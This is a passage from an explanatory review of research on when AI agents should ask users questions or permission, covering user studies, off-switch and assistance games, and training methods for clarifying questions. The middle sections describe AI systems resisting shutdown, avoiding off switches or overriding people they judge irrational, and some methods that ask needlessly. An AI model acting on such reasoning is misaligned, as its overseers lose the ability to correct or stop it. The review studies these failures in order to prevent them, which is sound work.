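Undoing an agent's mistake usually takes more than a one-sentence correction from the user. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, people typically had to check the result, search the agent's steps for the error, correct it, and have the agent redo everything after that point. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

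The researchers used this pattern to calculate when an agent should pause for a check to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, these checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred them. The saving depends on how often agents make mistakes. The researchers assumed agents as error-prone as those of 2025, and a more reliable agent would need fewer pauses. The checks address mistakes in carrying out a task, so they may miss a misread request if the agent carries out every step correctly.

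People also miss many mistakes. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging for someone to install it. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

People who had answered no questions accepted 39% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, and later said they had noticed the specific problem in only half of them. That is far below the 89% that the sales report example requires, though the participants had less at stake than somebody about to present figures to a boss. The faults also broke requirements that people could read in their instructions. A wrong assumption may be easier to catch if the assistant states it in its first line than if it leaves it unstated.

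People scrutinized recommendations even less when the assistant asked questions first. Those who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged. They accepted 60% of faults in parts of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% of other faults. Some of the extra trust was justified, because the recommendations took their preferences into account, and they also accepted more of the correct ones. But a clarifying question can reassure people about things it hasn't settled. So an assistant that asks a few questions should still show its assumptions, including those about what it has just asked.

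### When nobody corrects the assumption

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent acts on an incomplete request and gets no correction. They tested deep research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out, they collected the queries of three junior researchers over two weeks and compared the first version of each query with the last. Among the 176 pairs in which the last version added information, the first version lacked a limit such as a period or place in 45%, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

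The researchers removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions and scored the agents' reports against the original questions. With all these details missing, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. The citations were no less accurate, so a reader who checked the sources could find them sound even when the report was on the wrong subject. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. When the researchers left out the tonsil removal, an agent called DR Tulu wrote largely about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

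The researchers sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. These are the shares on ResearchQA, one of the three tests, when all the details were missing:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
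| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Stating assumptions was more common on another test, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so in 51% of its responses. But in three of the four conditions, which differed in what the researchers had removed, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing.

This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps the agents missed may have been mild, with the obvious reading usually right, while the gaps they noticed were harder to fill. A fair comparison would have the same agent answer the same queries with and without stating its assumptions.

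The experiment also left out the user's reply, although the main reason to state an assumption is to let the user correct it. A report that opened with the wrong assumption got no credit for making the mistake easy to correct. The results still show that an assumption has little value if nobody reads it, and that many agents would have had none to state because they didn't notice the gap. Long reports are also a difficult case for acting first, because the user may have to read several pages and then wait for a new search. An editable plan, like the one in ChatGPT, lets the user make the correction before the search begins.

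### Showing people what the agent decided

If an agent doesn't recognise its own assumptions, another program can look for them. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a side panel called Sidecar that reads an agent's work while the agent runs. It lists choices the user never specified, such as the formula a party-planning app uses to calculate how many dishes guests should bring. It also suggests directions to explore and lets the user ask about the work without interrupting the agent. They tested it with 16 people who made either short videos or small web tools, once with the panel and once without.

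Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw that the agent wasn't building the game they wanted and stepped in. Without the panel, they had understood what it was doing only when they saw the finished screen. Participants also noticed gaps in their own instructions, and one found "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about." Even a poor suggestion could help. One participant, who was making a restaurant advertisement with dogs in it, rejected ideas about the dogs' personalities, but reading them prompted the idea of a closing shot with the restaurant's logo.

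This extra attention took effort. The median rating for mental demand was 5 out of 7 with the panel and 2.5 without it. A designer with no coding background wanted to know where the font and spacing came from, but the panel showed her choices about an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent. An agent makes far too many choices to list them all, and selecting the important ones is much the same problem as choosing a few questions to ask. The study was small, with one session per person, and it tested the panel as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the listed decisions from that of the chat. It also didn't measure whether the finished videos and tools were better.

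Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested whether it helps to show people what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. They asked 48 people with some training in statistics to estimate two relationships, such as the effect of having children on the rate of extramarital affairs. For one relationship, each participant saw a single AI-generated analysis of the data, and for the other they saw three or nine that made different but defensible choices, such as which other factors to take into account.

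People relied less on extreme results when they could see the alternatives. They gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the result) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also spent 138 seconds longer on the analyses and found the task more demanding. Showing nine alternatives instead of three made little further difference. Few people would have thought of the alternatives themselves, since only six named a specific change to the analysis when the researchers asked what they would try next.

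The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result, so the experiment shows how far an unlucky choice can mislead people, not a typical one. There was also no correct answer to compare people's estimates with. Still, any policy that relies on corrections has a problem if people rarely consider what the agent could have done differently. An agent that writes "I controlled for age and income" has stated an assumption, but the reader doesn't learn from it that a different choice would reverse the result.

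Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that the children live in the state and finds the resident price. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the website, finds no error and tells it to buy the tickets, but then has to pay a surcharge at the door. Asking about residency at the start would have prevented this, but so would showing both prices. Looking up a second price takes very little effort, so the agent can safely act first until it reaches the payment page.

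## Continuing to ask where mistakes cannot be undone

Acting first works only if a correction can repair the damage. Suppose an assistant is clearing space on a user's drive and deletes the only copy of the family photographs. The user may object as soon as the assistant reports the deletion, but the assistant cannot restore the photographs.

In principle, weighing a question's benefit against the burden of answering it allows for this, because the developer can assign a very large loss to the deletion. If losing the photographs is as bad as answering 100,000 questions, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.999% sure that the user doesn't want them. But hardly any systems estimate probabilities that accurately, and an assistant that is 99.9999% confident when it should be 99% confident will delete without asking. Small risks also add up. An assistant with a 99.9% chance of avoiding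 disaster each time it acts has only a 37% chance of avoiding it across 1,000 such actions.

### Chances that multiply

Most methods for learning while acting aim for a low average loss, so the system can try different actions, see what works, and make up for early mistakes later. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a product of payoffs instead of an average. In each round, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a human mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. The product of these payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A system that is perfectly safe in 999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in one has an average payoff of 0.999 but a product of zero.

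The system never observes these payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Ideally, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the system asks approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

To ask less often, the system has to apply advice about one situation to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that this is fairly safe when the situations are similar. Under their assumption, doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.01 and the distance is 0.1, applying the advice adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

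Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, if a system's rate of asking falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that case, the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

The proof relies on many small risks adding up. Imagine a million rounds, with situations spread evenly along a line that has 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help to predict it in the next. A system that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it is wrong in about 45% of rounds. If L is 1, each wrong action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but after 450,000 wrong actions the system has only about a 1 in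 77,000 chance of having avoided one.

The second theorem shows that a safe system need not keep asking at a steady rate for ever if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. The first theorem, quoted alone, suggests otherwise. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. Suppose the mentor approves all payments below some limit and refuses the rest. Any single payment could be approved or refused, depending on the limit, but no such policy approves £500 and refuses £50, so the VC dimension is 1. In the example with 10,000 sections, either of the two actions could be the safe one in each section, so the dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit as sections are added.

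Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The result also holds when an adversary picks every situation, provided the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Slightly simplified, the algorithm works like this:

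1. It starts with a finite list of candidate policies that closely approximates every policy the mentor might have, all with equal weight.
2. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of each candidate that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action this candidate recommends.
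4. It searches the earlier situations that led it to ask for help, looking for the most similar one in which the mentor took that same action. If even this one is too different, it asks.
5. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

The weights limit how often the system departs from what the mentor would do, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each departure can be. For example, before deleting a video, an assistant would need to find a similar file that the mentor had deleted.

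Unlike a system that uses a confidence threshold, this one has to ask when it has no similar case to support the action, even if nearly all the weight is on one candidate. This gives it some protection against being confidently wrong, as long as it measures similarity correctly.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because the system learns to be about as safe as the person it asks. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor's policy never changes, so the guarantee doesn't cover a mentor who stops reading requests after the first hundred.

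An assistant could avoid deleting the wrong file by never deleting anything, so avoiding catastrophe is not enough. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that also have to do their job. In the paper's model, there are some situations the system cannot leave, and nobody resets it after a mistake. If one untried action leads to permanently high rewards and another to permanently low ones, a system without help can only guess between them.

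The proof splits the system's shortfall into two parts: ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have, and choosing worse actions in the situations it does reach. The guarantee against catastrophe covers any definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption, so the proof can treat ending up in a worse situation as a catastrophe. It follows that the average shortfall per round and the rate of asking both approach zero.

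However, the rate may fall very slowly. Leaving out constant factors, the limit Plaut and colleagues prove is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a situation. After a million rounds, the limit is about 3% with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with 100. With ten features, reaching 10% would take 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which remains an open problem. They expect that starting with a set of past decisions would help a great deal, because the algorithm now learns only by asking.

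Sometimes nobody is available to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which is always worth zero. Acting is worth at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The system starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. It follows that policy only within a trusted region around those situations, and only where the results so far don't show that acting is harmful.

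Liaw and Plaut prove that a system that always acts in the first round, without checking how familiar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also show that if every situation is far from familiar, the system should never act, because it has no safe way to find out whether acting would help. A file assistant could use this cautious approach overnight by leaving doubtful files alone until the user wakes up, but a car on a motorway could not, because doing nothing there is not safe.

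### Learning what the person wants

These results measure the system against a mentor's decisions. A second line of research has the system pursue a person's goals without being told what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what produces it. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human a reason to teach it.

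In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples in some unknown proportion. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.53 to the human and a staple 0.47. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.06. The robot would probably conclude that paperclips are much better and make 90, worth 47.7. If the human instead makes one of each, for a reward of 1, the robot can infer that the human values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.06 on the first two items but gains 2.3 on the robot's. A person who knows that a system is learning may therefore give more informative answers than one who is just doing a task.

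Solving such games is hard when there are many possible goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first approach that works at scale, in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to asking permission. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human it doesn't know. It can act straight away, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only if it is good for them.

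Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the human, but the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

| Probability that the action is good | Worth of acting | Worth of waiting | Gain from waiting |
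|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. They point out that the same reasoning shows that free information never has negative value. Their game has no penalty for asking, though. If waiting reduces the payoff by 1, the robot in the example should stop asking permission once it is more than 90% sure.

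People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 at a probability of 0.6, which is still better than acting. At 0.95 it is worth 8.5, less than the 9 for acting. In this example, the robot should wait only while it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. That can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But it also means that a robot has a reason to override people if it estimates that their judgement is poor.

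*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the earlier work to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

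### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into a general objection.

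A system that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it, because they know something it doesn't. But it can often do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no more reason to defer to them. A system that plans ahead can foresee this, so it may resist being switched off now to act on its better knowledge later.

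If a system's model of people is wrong, more evidence may only make it more confident in the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only of the colour. Once people tell it their favourite colour is red, it has no reason to ask them anything else.

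Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. If the system can never find out whether people want paperclips or staples, it will eventually stop looking and choose whatever does best on average, such as a mixture of the two. It then behaves just like a system with a fixed goal.

Stuart Russell, who worked on the two games and the catastrophe theorems, replied to the objection in an exchange reported by Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a system that starts with weak assumptions will act cautiously, ask permission and approach the truth gradually. It could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. Even then, if it could still settle on a goal that differed from the true one by 0.1%, people would get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could get on their own.

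Yudkowsky answered that a system can stop asking while it is still uncertain. It stops when it expects the drawbacks of getting more information to outweigh the benefits, and by then its average estimate may be far from what people value. This is the ordinary value-of-information rule, so part of the objection applies even to an overconfident booking assistant. To resist shutdown, a system must also be able to plan ahead and interfere with its own off switch.

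The two sides disagree mainly about whether a system can end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence will correct. Russell's 99.9% figure is reassuring only if a small error in the model causes a small loss. An assistant might predict nearly all of a traveller's past choices with no concept of a nut allergy, and that omission could matter more than everything it got right.

### When the model of the person is wrong

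Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this kind of gap in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their simulations, a human who sometimes makes mistakes gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the human cares about each feature of the possible actions, then does what seems best, even if that means disobeying. If its model is correct, the robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the human is not perfectly rational.

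When the robot's model lacked features that mattered, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose an assistant considers only price and travel time, and a user in a wheelchair tells it to book a slower, more expensive flight on a more accessible plane. No preferences about price and time could justify that order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake. When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to at first but eventually did as well as one with the correct model.

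A robot can sometimes detect that its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. With their method of estimation, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always obey a first order. If the robot finds that it would often have disobeyed, it concludes that its model is inadequate and keeps obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

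*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes errors that such a test would miss. For example, a file assistant might treat "archive" and "delete" as one action and always carry it out by deleting. During the trial period, it sees the user choose this action repeatedly, so its predictions look perfect. When the trial ends, it starts deleting files the user would have archived.

Carey also constructs a game in which a robot has the correct reward function 90% of the time and one with a sign error the other 10%. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal chance, and the human knows which. The faulty robot always rates the risky action higher, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected result is negative whatever the human does.

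Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the order, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it does so, and the average is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Making it indifferent to being shut down works only if avoiding the switch takes some effort, because the robot will avoid the switch for even a slight gain.

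### Duties to ask

One response is to give the system a wider range of possible preferences. Milli and colleagues found that extra features did much less harm than missing ones, which supports this approach. But with more possibilities, the system usually has to ask more questions before it can settle on an answer. Carey also objects that reasoning over everything people might value is not computationally feasible, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which may contain errors.

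A standing permission requirement, like having to ask before charging a card, applies however confident the system is. The developer lists actions such as permanently deleting files, transferring money or publishing a document, and the system must get a person's approval before each one. This can take little of the user's time if the list is short. If an assistant takes 1,000 actions a month, ten of them on the list, and each approval takes half a minute, the user spends five minutes a month on approvals.

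Whether the requirement to ask is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the robot in the off-switch example assigns a 99.99% probability to the action being good, and waiting loses 1 unit of value. If that probability is correct, asking loses about 1. If the true probability is only 60% and a bad outcome is worth −10, asking gains 3, so the requirement is worthwhile only if the robot is this overconfident in more than a quarter of cases. If a bad outcome is worth −1,000, asking gains 399 when the robot is this overconfident, and the requirement is worthwhile if that happens more than about once in 440 cases. The developer has to do this calculation in advance because the robot's own probabilities may be wrong.

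*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds a duty of this kind into the system's goals. According to *The Oversight Game*, the approach ranks several utilities and doesn't require the system to be uncertain about people's preferences. A lower-ranked utility counts only when the higher ones don't settle the choice, so if deferring to people ranks above completing the task, no benefit to the task can justify ignoring them. Nayebi proves that a small set of such utilities guarantees the system accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game. The guarantee holds only if the system actually has these utilities, so it doesn't protect against a programming error like the one in Carey's game.

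Carey would rather put the protection in a small, separate module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Developers could check its code thoroughly, and it should keep working even if the system's model of people is badly wrong. The system must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves how to ensure this as an unsolved problem.

For an ordinary assistant, a separate safeguard can be simple. A bank can refuse to make a large transfer until the customer confirms it in the bank's own app. A storage service can keep deleted files for 30 days, which protects the family photographs even if the assistant can't tell archiving from deleting. Keeping the files also makes most deletions reversible, so the assistant needs to ask fewer questions.

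## Training a model to know when it has asked enough

Formulas, thresholds, limits and approval lists all require someone to write the stopping rule in advance. A developer can instead train a model on many conversations, scoring the outcome of each, so that the model learns when another question is worth asking.

This approach avoids some of the problems with calculating a question's value. The model doesn't have to state probabilities for what the user might want or work out a question's value from them, which GPT-4.1 did badly in the animal game. If a model asks a useless kind of question, the conversations that contain it score no better, so training can make the model ask it less. Scoring the whole conversation also credits a question for the later questions its answer makes possible, which one-step lookahead ignores. The model can also pick up cues that people might not think to put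 in a formula, such as replies that get shorter or a request worded with unusual care.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Chat assistants usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare possible replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches assistants not to ask. Raters usually see only the next reply, so they tend to prefer a complete answer, even one based on a guess, to a question whose benefit comes later. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite an earlier finding that RLHF was associated with fewer follow-up questions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

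Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to judge a question by the conversation that follows. Suppose ten people ask for a flight to London, and seven want the cheapest flight while three want a direct one. If they rate only the assistant's next reply, booking the cheapest flight may well beat asking a question by seven votes to three. If each person instead answers the question and sees the resulting booking, asking satisfies all ten, while booking the cheapest flight immediately satisfies only seven. If all ten had wanted the cheapest flight, asking and booking immediately would tie, and the method breaks ties in favour of acting without asking.

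The researchers used simulated users instead of raters. They took factual questions that several annotators had answered differently, and for each answer they simulated a user who expected it. For each factual question, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. The researchers ranked these replies by how many users ended up with the answer they expected, then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

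The researchers scored how well the system's answers matched the ones users expected, from 0 to 100, on the AmbigQA test set. With Llama 3 8B as the base model and one clarifying question every time, training on judgements of the whole conversation raised the score from 31.5 to 36.5. Training instead on the judgements of a model that had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies gave 30.9. Judging the whole conversation also worked better with two other base models.

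Asking raised scores even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9 with Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general. But part of the benefit may come from the simulated user, which knew the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but other replies may still have hinted at it.

They also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, it answered directly 44% of the time and scored 24.3. Choosing the same share of direct answers at random scored 23.4. A separate model that predicted whether a question was ambiguous agreed with human labels more often (59.0% against 53.7%) but led to slightly worse answers. Knowing when to ask therefore takes more than recognising ambiguity, since a question is wasted if the model can't use the reply. The method allows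 only one clarifying question, so it teaches a model whether to ask but not when to stop.

### Learning what to ask

STaR-GATE trains a model to ask better questions. A second model plays a user, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn, with a detailed life story. GPT-4 sees the story and writes an ideal response to the user's request. The model in training holds ten conversations with the user, and STaR-GATE keeps the one that makes the ideal response most probable. The conversations come from a set of 25,500 combinations of user and task. After two rounds of training on the kept conversations, the model gave responses that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's in 72% of cases.

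Andukuri and colleagues had a program set the length of each conversation at random, up to three turns, so the model never learned when to stop asking. When they trained it on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. They prevented this by including a final response in every training example.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. The score combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for the amount of text. The penalty encourages short conversations, although the engagement rating may encourage longer ones. On average, the trained models did 18.5% better, in relative terms, than the best untrained alternative at simulated writing, coding and maths tasks. In maths, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5%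 to 16.5%. The untrained alternative's prompt encouraged it to ask questions, and it sometimes asked unnecessary ones.

### Pairs that differ by one question

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to decide when to stop. Simply showing the model conversations that ended at a good moment can teach it the wrong lesson. In the paper's tests, a model trained in roughly this way became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the conversation contained.

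CaRT uses pairs of conversations that differ only in the last question and answer. Suppose a simulated patient complains of a racing heart, and a diagnosing model identifies a panic attack in 20% of its attempts. The doctor asks whether the episodes start suddenly and pass within minutes, and the patient says yes. The success rate rises to 80%, so the model should stop. In the other version, the doctor asks about a family history of diabetes, the success rate stays at 20%, and the model should continue. Both conversations are equally long, so length can't explain why the model should stop in one and continue in the other.

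To build these pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o play both doctor and patient, and had Llama 3.1 8B attempt a diagnosis 50 times after every answer. They looked for answers that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, then had GPT-4o replace the last question until the rate fell below 30%. This produced 1,950 conversations. They added earlier parts of conversations, where the right decision was to continue, bringing the total to 4,780 examples. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each decision, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on the decisions and reasons together.

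The paper compares each model with a baseline that always asks the same number of questions, equal to that model's average. CaRT beat its baseline by more than the untrained model or the model with simple training did. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, CaRT's lead was smaller, but the other two models did worse than their baselines. CaRT also helped a model decide when to stop thinking about competition maths problems, and the model got more answers right with less text.

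The written reasons had a mixed effect. On 102 test conversations, half with enough information and half without, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7% of the time. Training on the pairs without reasons raised this to 84.9%, but adding the reasons lowered it to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues think the version trained without reasons was fitted too closely to this kind of example. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 77.4% for the version trained with reasons and 64.5% for the one trained without, but that test used only about 30 conversations, too few to settle whether the reasons help.

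A further experiment added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for stopping when the diagnosing model would be right at least half the time and for continuing otherwise. This amounts to a 50% confidence threshold based on measured accuracy instead of the model's own estimate. The reward included no penalty per question, and the conversations became longer. The tests left out conversations in which the success rate never reached 10%. With real patients, a model would need to recognise those cases and refer the person to somebody else instead of continuing to ask questions.

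### Rewarding what the reply adds

In CaRT, a separate model chooses the questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a method called CIGAsk to train one model both to choose questions and to decide whether to ask. The CIGAsk reward has three parts.

The model gets a reward of up to 1 for the accuracy of its final answer. It also gets a reward for each question, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. If that probability is 10% without the reply and 40% with it, the counterfactual information gain is the natural logarithm of 40/10, about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3 to give a reward of about 0.42. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" gets little reward, because the reply doesn't make the correct answer more probable.

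The third part depends on whether human annotators marked the request as ambiguous. If they did, the model gains 0.3 for asking about it and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request was clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly.

The main test, PACIFIC, consists of questions about company accounts, such as one that asks for an amount without saying which year. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the full reward and with parts of it removed:

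| Reward for asking | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and ambiguity bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The last row is evidence against the idea that a model can learn when to ask from outcomes alone. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model hardly ever asked, even though asking would have helped. It started from a version that never asked, so it had few chances to learn that asking helps. The human labels were the main reason the model asked.

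Asking for clarification on 26% of clear requests is also worse than it sounds, because only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, around 60% of the model's clarifying conversations were about requests that were already clear. The results depend on the base model. After the same training, Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification on about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

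The copy of the model that measures information gain has to stay frozen. When Li and colleagues measured it with the model being trained instead, so that the model was in effect scoring its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607. They ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The ambiguity bonus is the same for one question as for three, so it teaches the model whether to ask at all but not whether to ask again.

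### Comparing a question with carrying on

CLEAT, a method from Huang and colleagues, trains a system on the difference a question makes to its own results. To measure that difference, the agent continues a conversation several times from the same point with the same simulated user. It does so twice without any prompting and three times after asking a specific question, usually dividing those three between two different questions. The value of a question is the average score after asking it minus the average score of the unprompted runs. Because the unprompted agent may still ask its own questions, a question gets no credit for information the agent would have obtained anyway.

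A small network called the controller learns to predict these values. When the system is in use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise carries on without asking. The agent and the controller train together because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. For example, if an agent succeeds 60% of the time without asking a question and 90% of the time after asking it, the question is worth 30 percentage points. Once the agent has learned to succeed 90% of the time without asking, the same question may be worth nothing. Freezing the controller early in training lowered average scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points on the six tests where the researchers tried it.

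With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On a travel task it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the next best method, but on customer service for a telecoms company it led by less than one point. CLEAT also scored well above an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' VoI method on the travel task, but this doesn't settle whether learning beats calculation, because CLEAT also trained the agent to use the answers, while the VoI version used an untrained model. In the breakfast test, REVOIR's calculations beat a model fine-tuned to ask questions.

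Huang and colleagues report two results for CLEAT on IN3, a set of instructions, some of which lack important details. CLEAT asked a question on 85.6% of the underspecified instructions, but an agent that always asked would score 100% on this measure. CLEAT also chose correctly between asking and going ahead on 83.95% of all instructions, including the complete ones, where asking was a mistake.

CLEAT's overall figure of 83.95% is an average of its results on underspecified and complete instructions. Since this is lower than the 85.6% for underspecified instructions, CLEAT must have done worse than 83.95% on the complete ones, which means it asked needlessly on more than 16% of them. If half the instructions were complete, the rate would be about 18%, and if only a tenth were, about 31%.

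Neither figure measures whether CLEAT asked enough. It had recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, when it gave its final answer. On another test, AskMind, it obtained everything it needed in only 34.9% of tasks, although it answered 48.4% correctly. These were the best results of any method tested, but they suggest that models learn to start asking more easily than to keep asking until they have what they need.

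### Learning from simulated users

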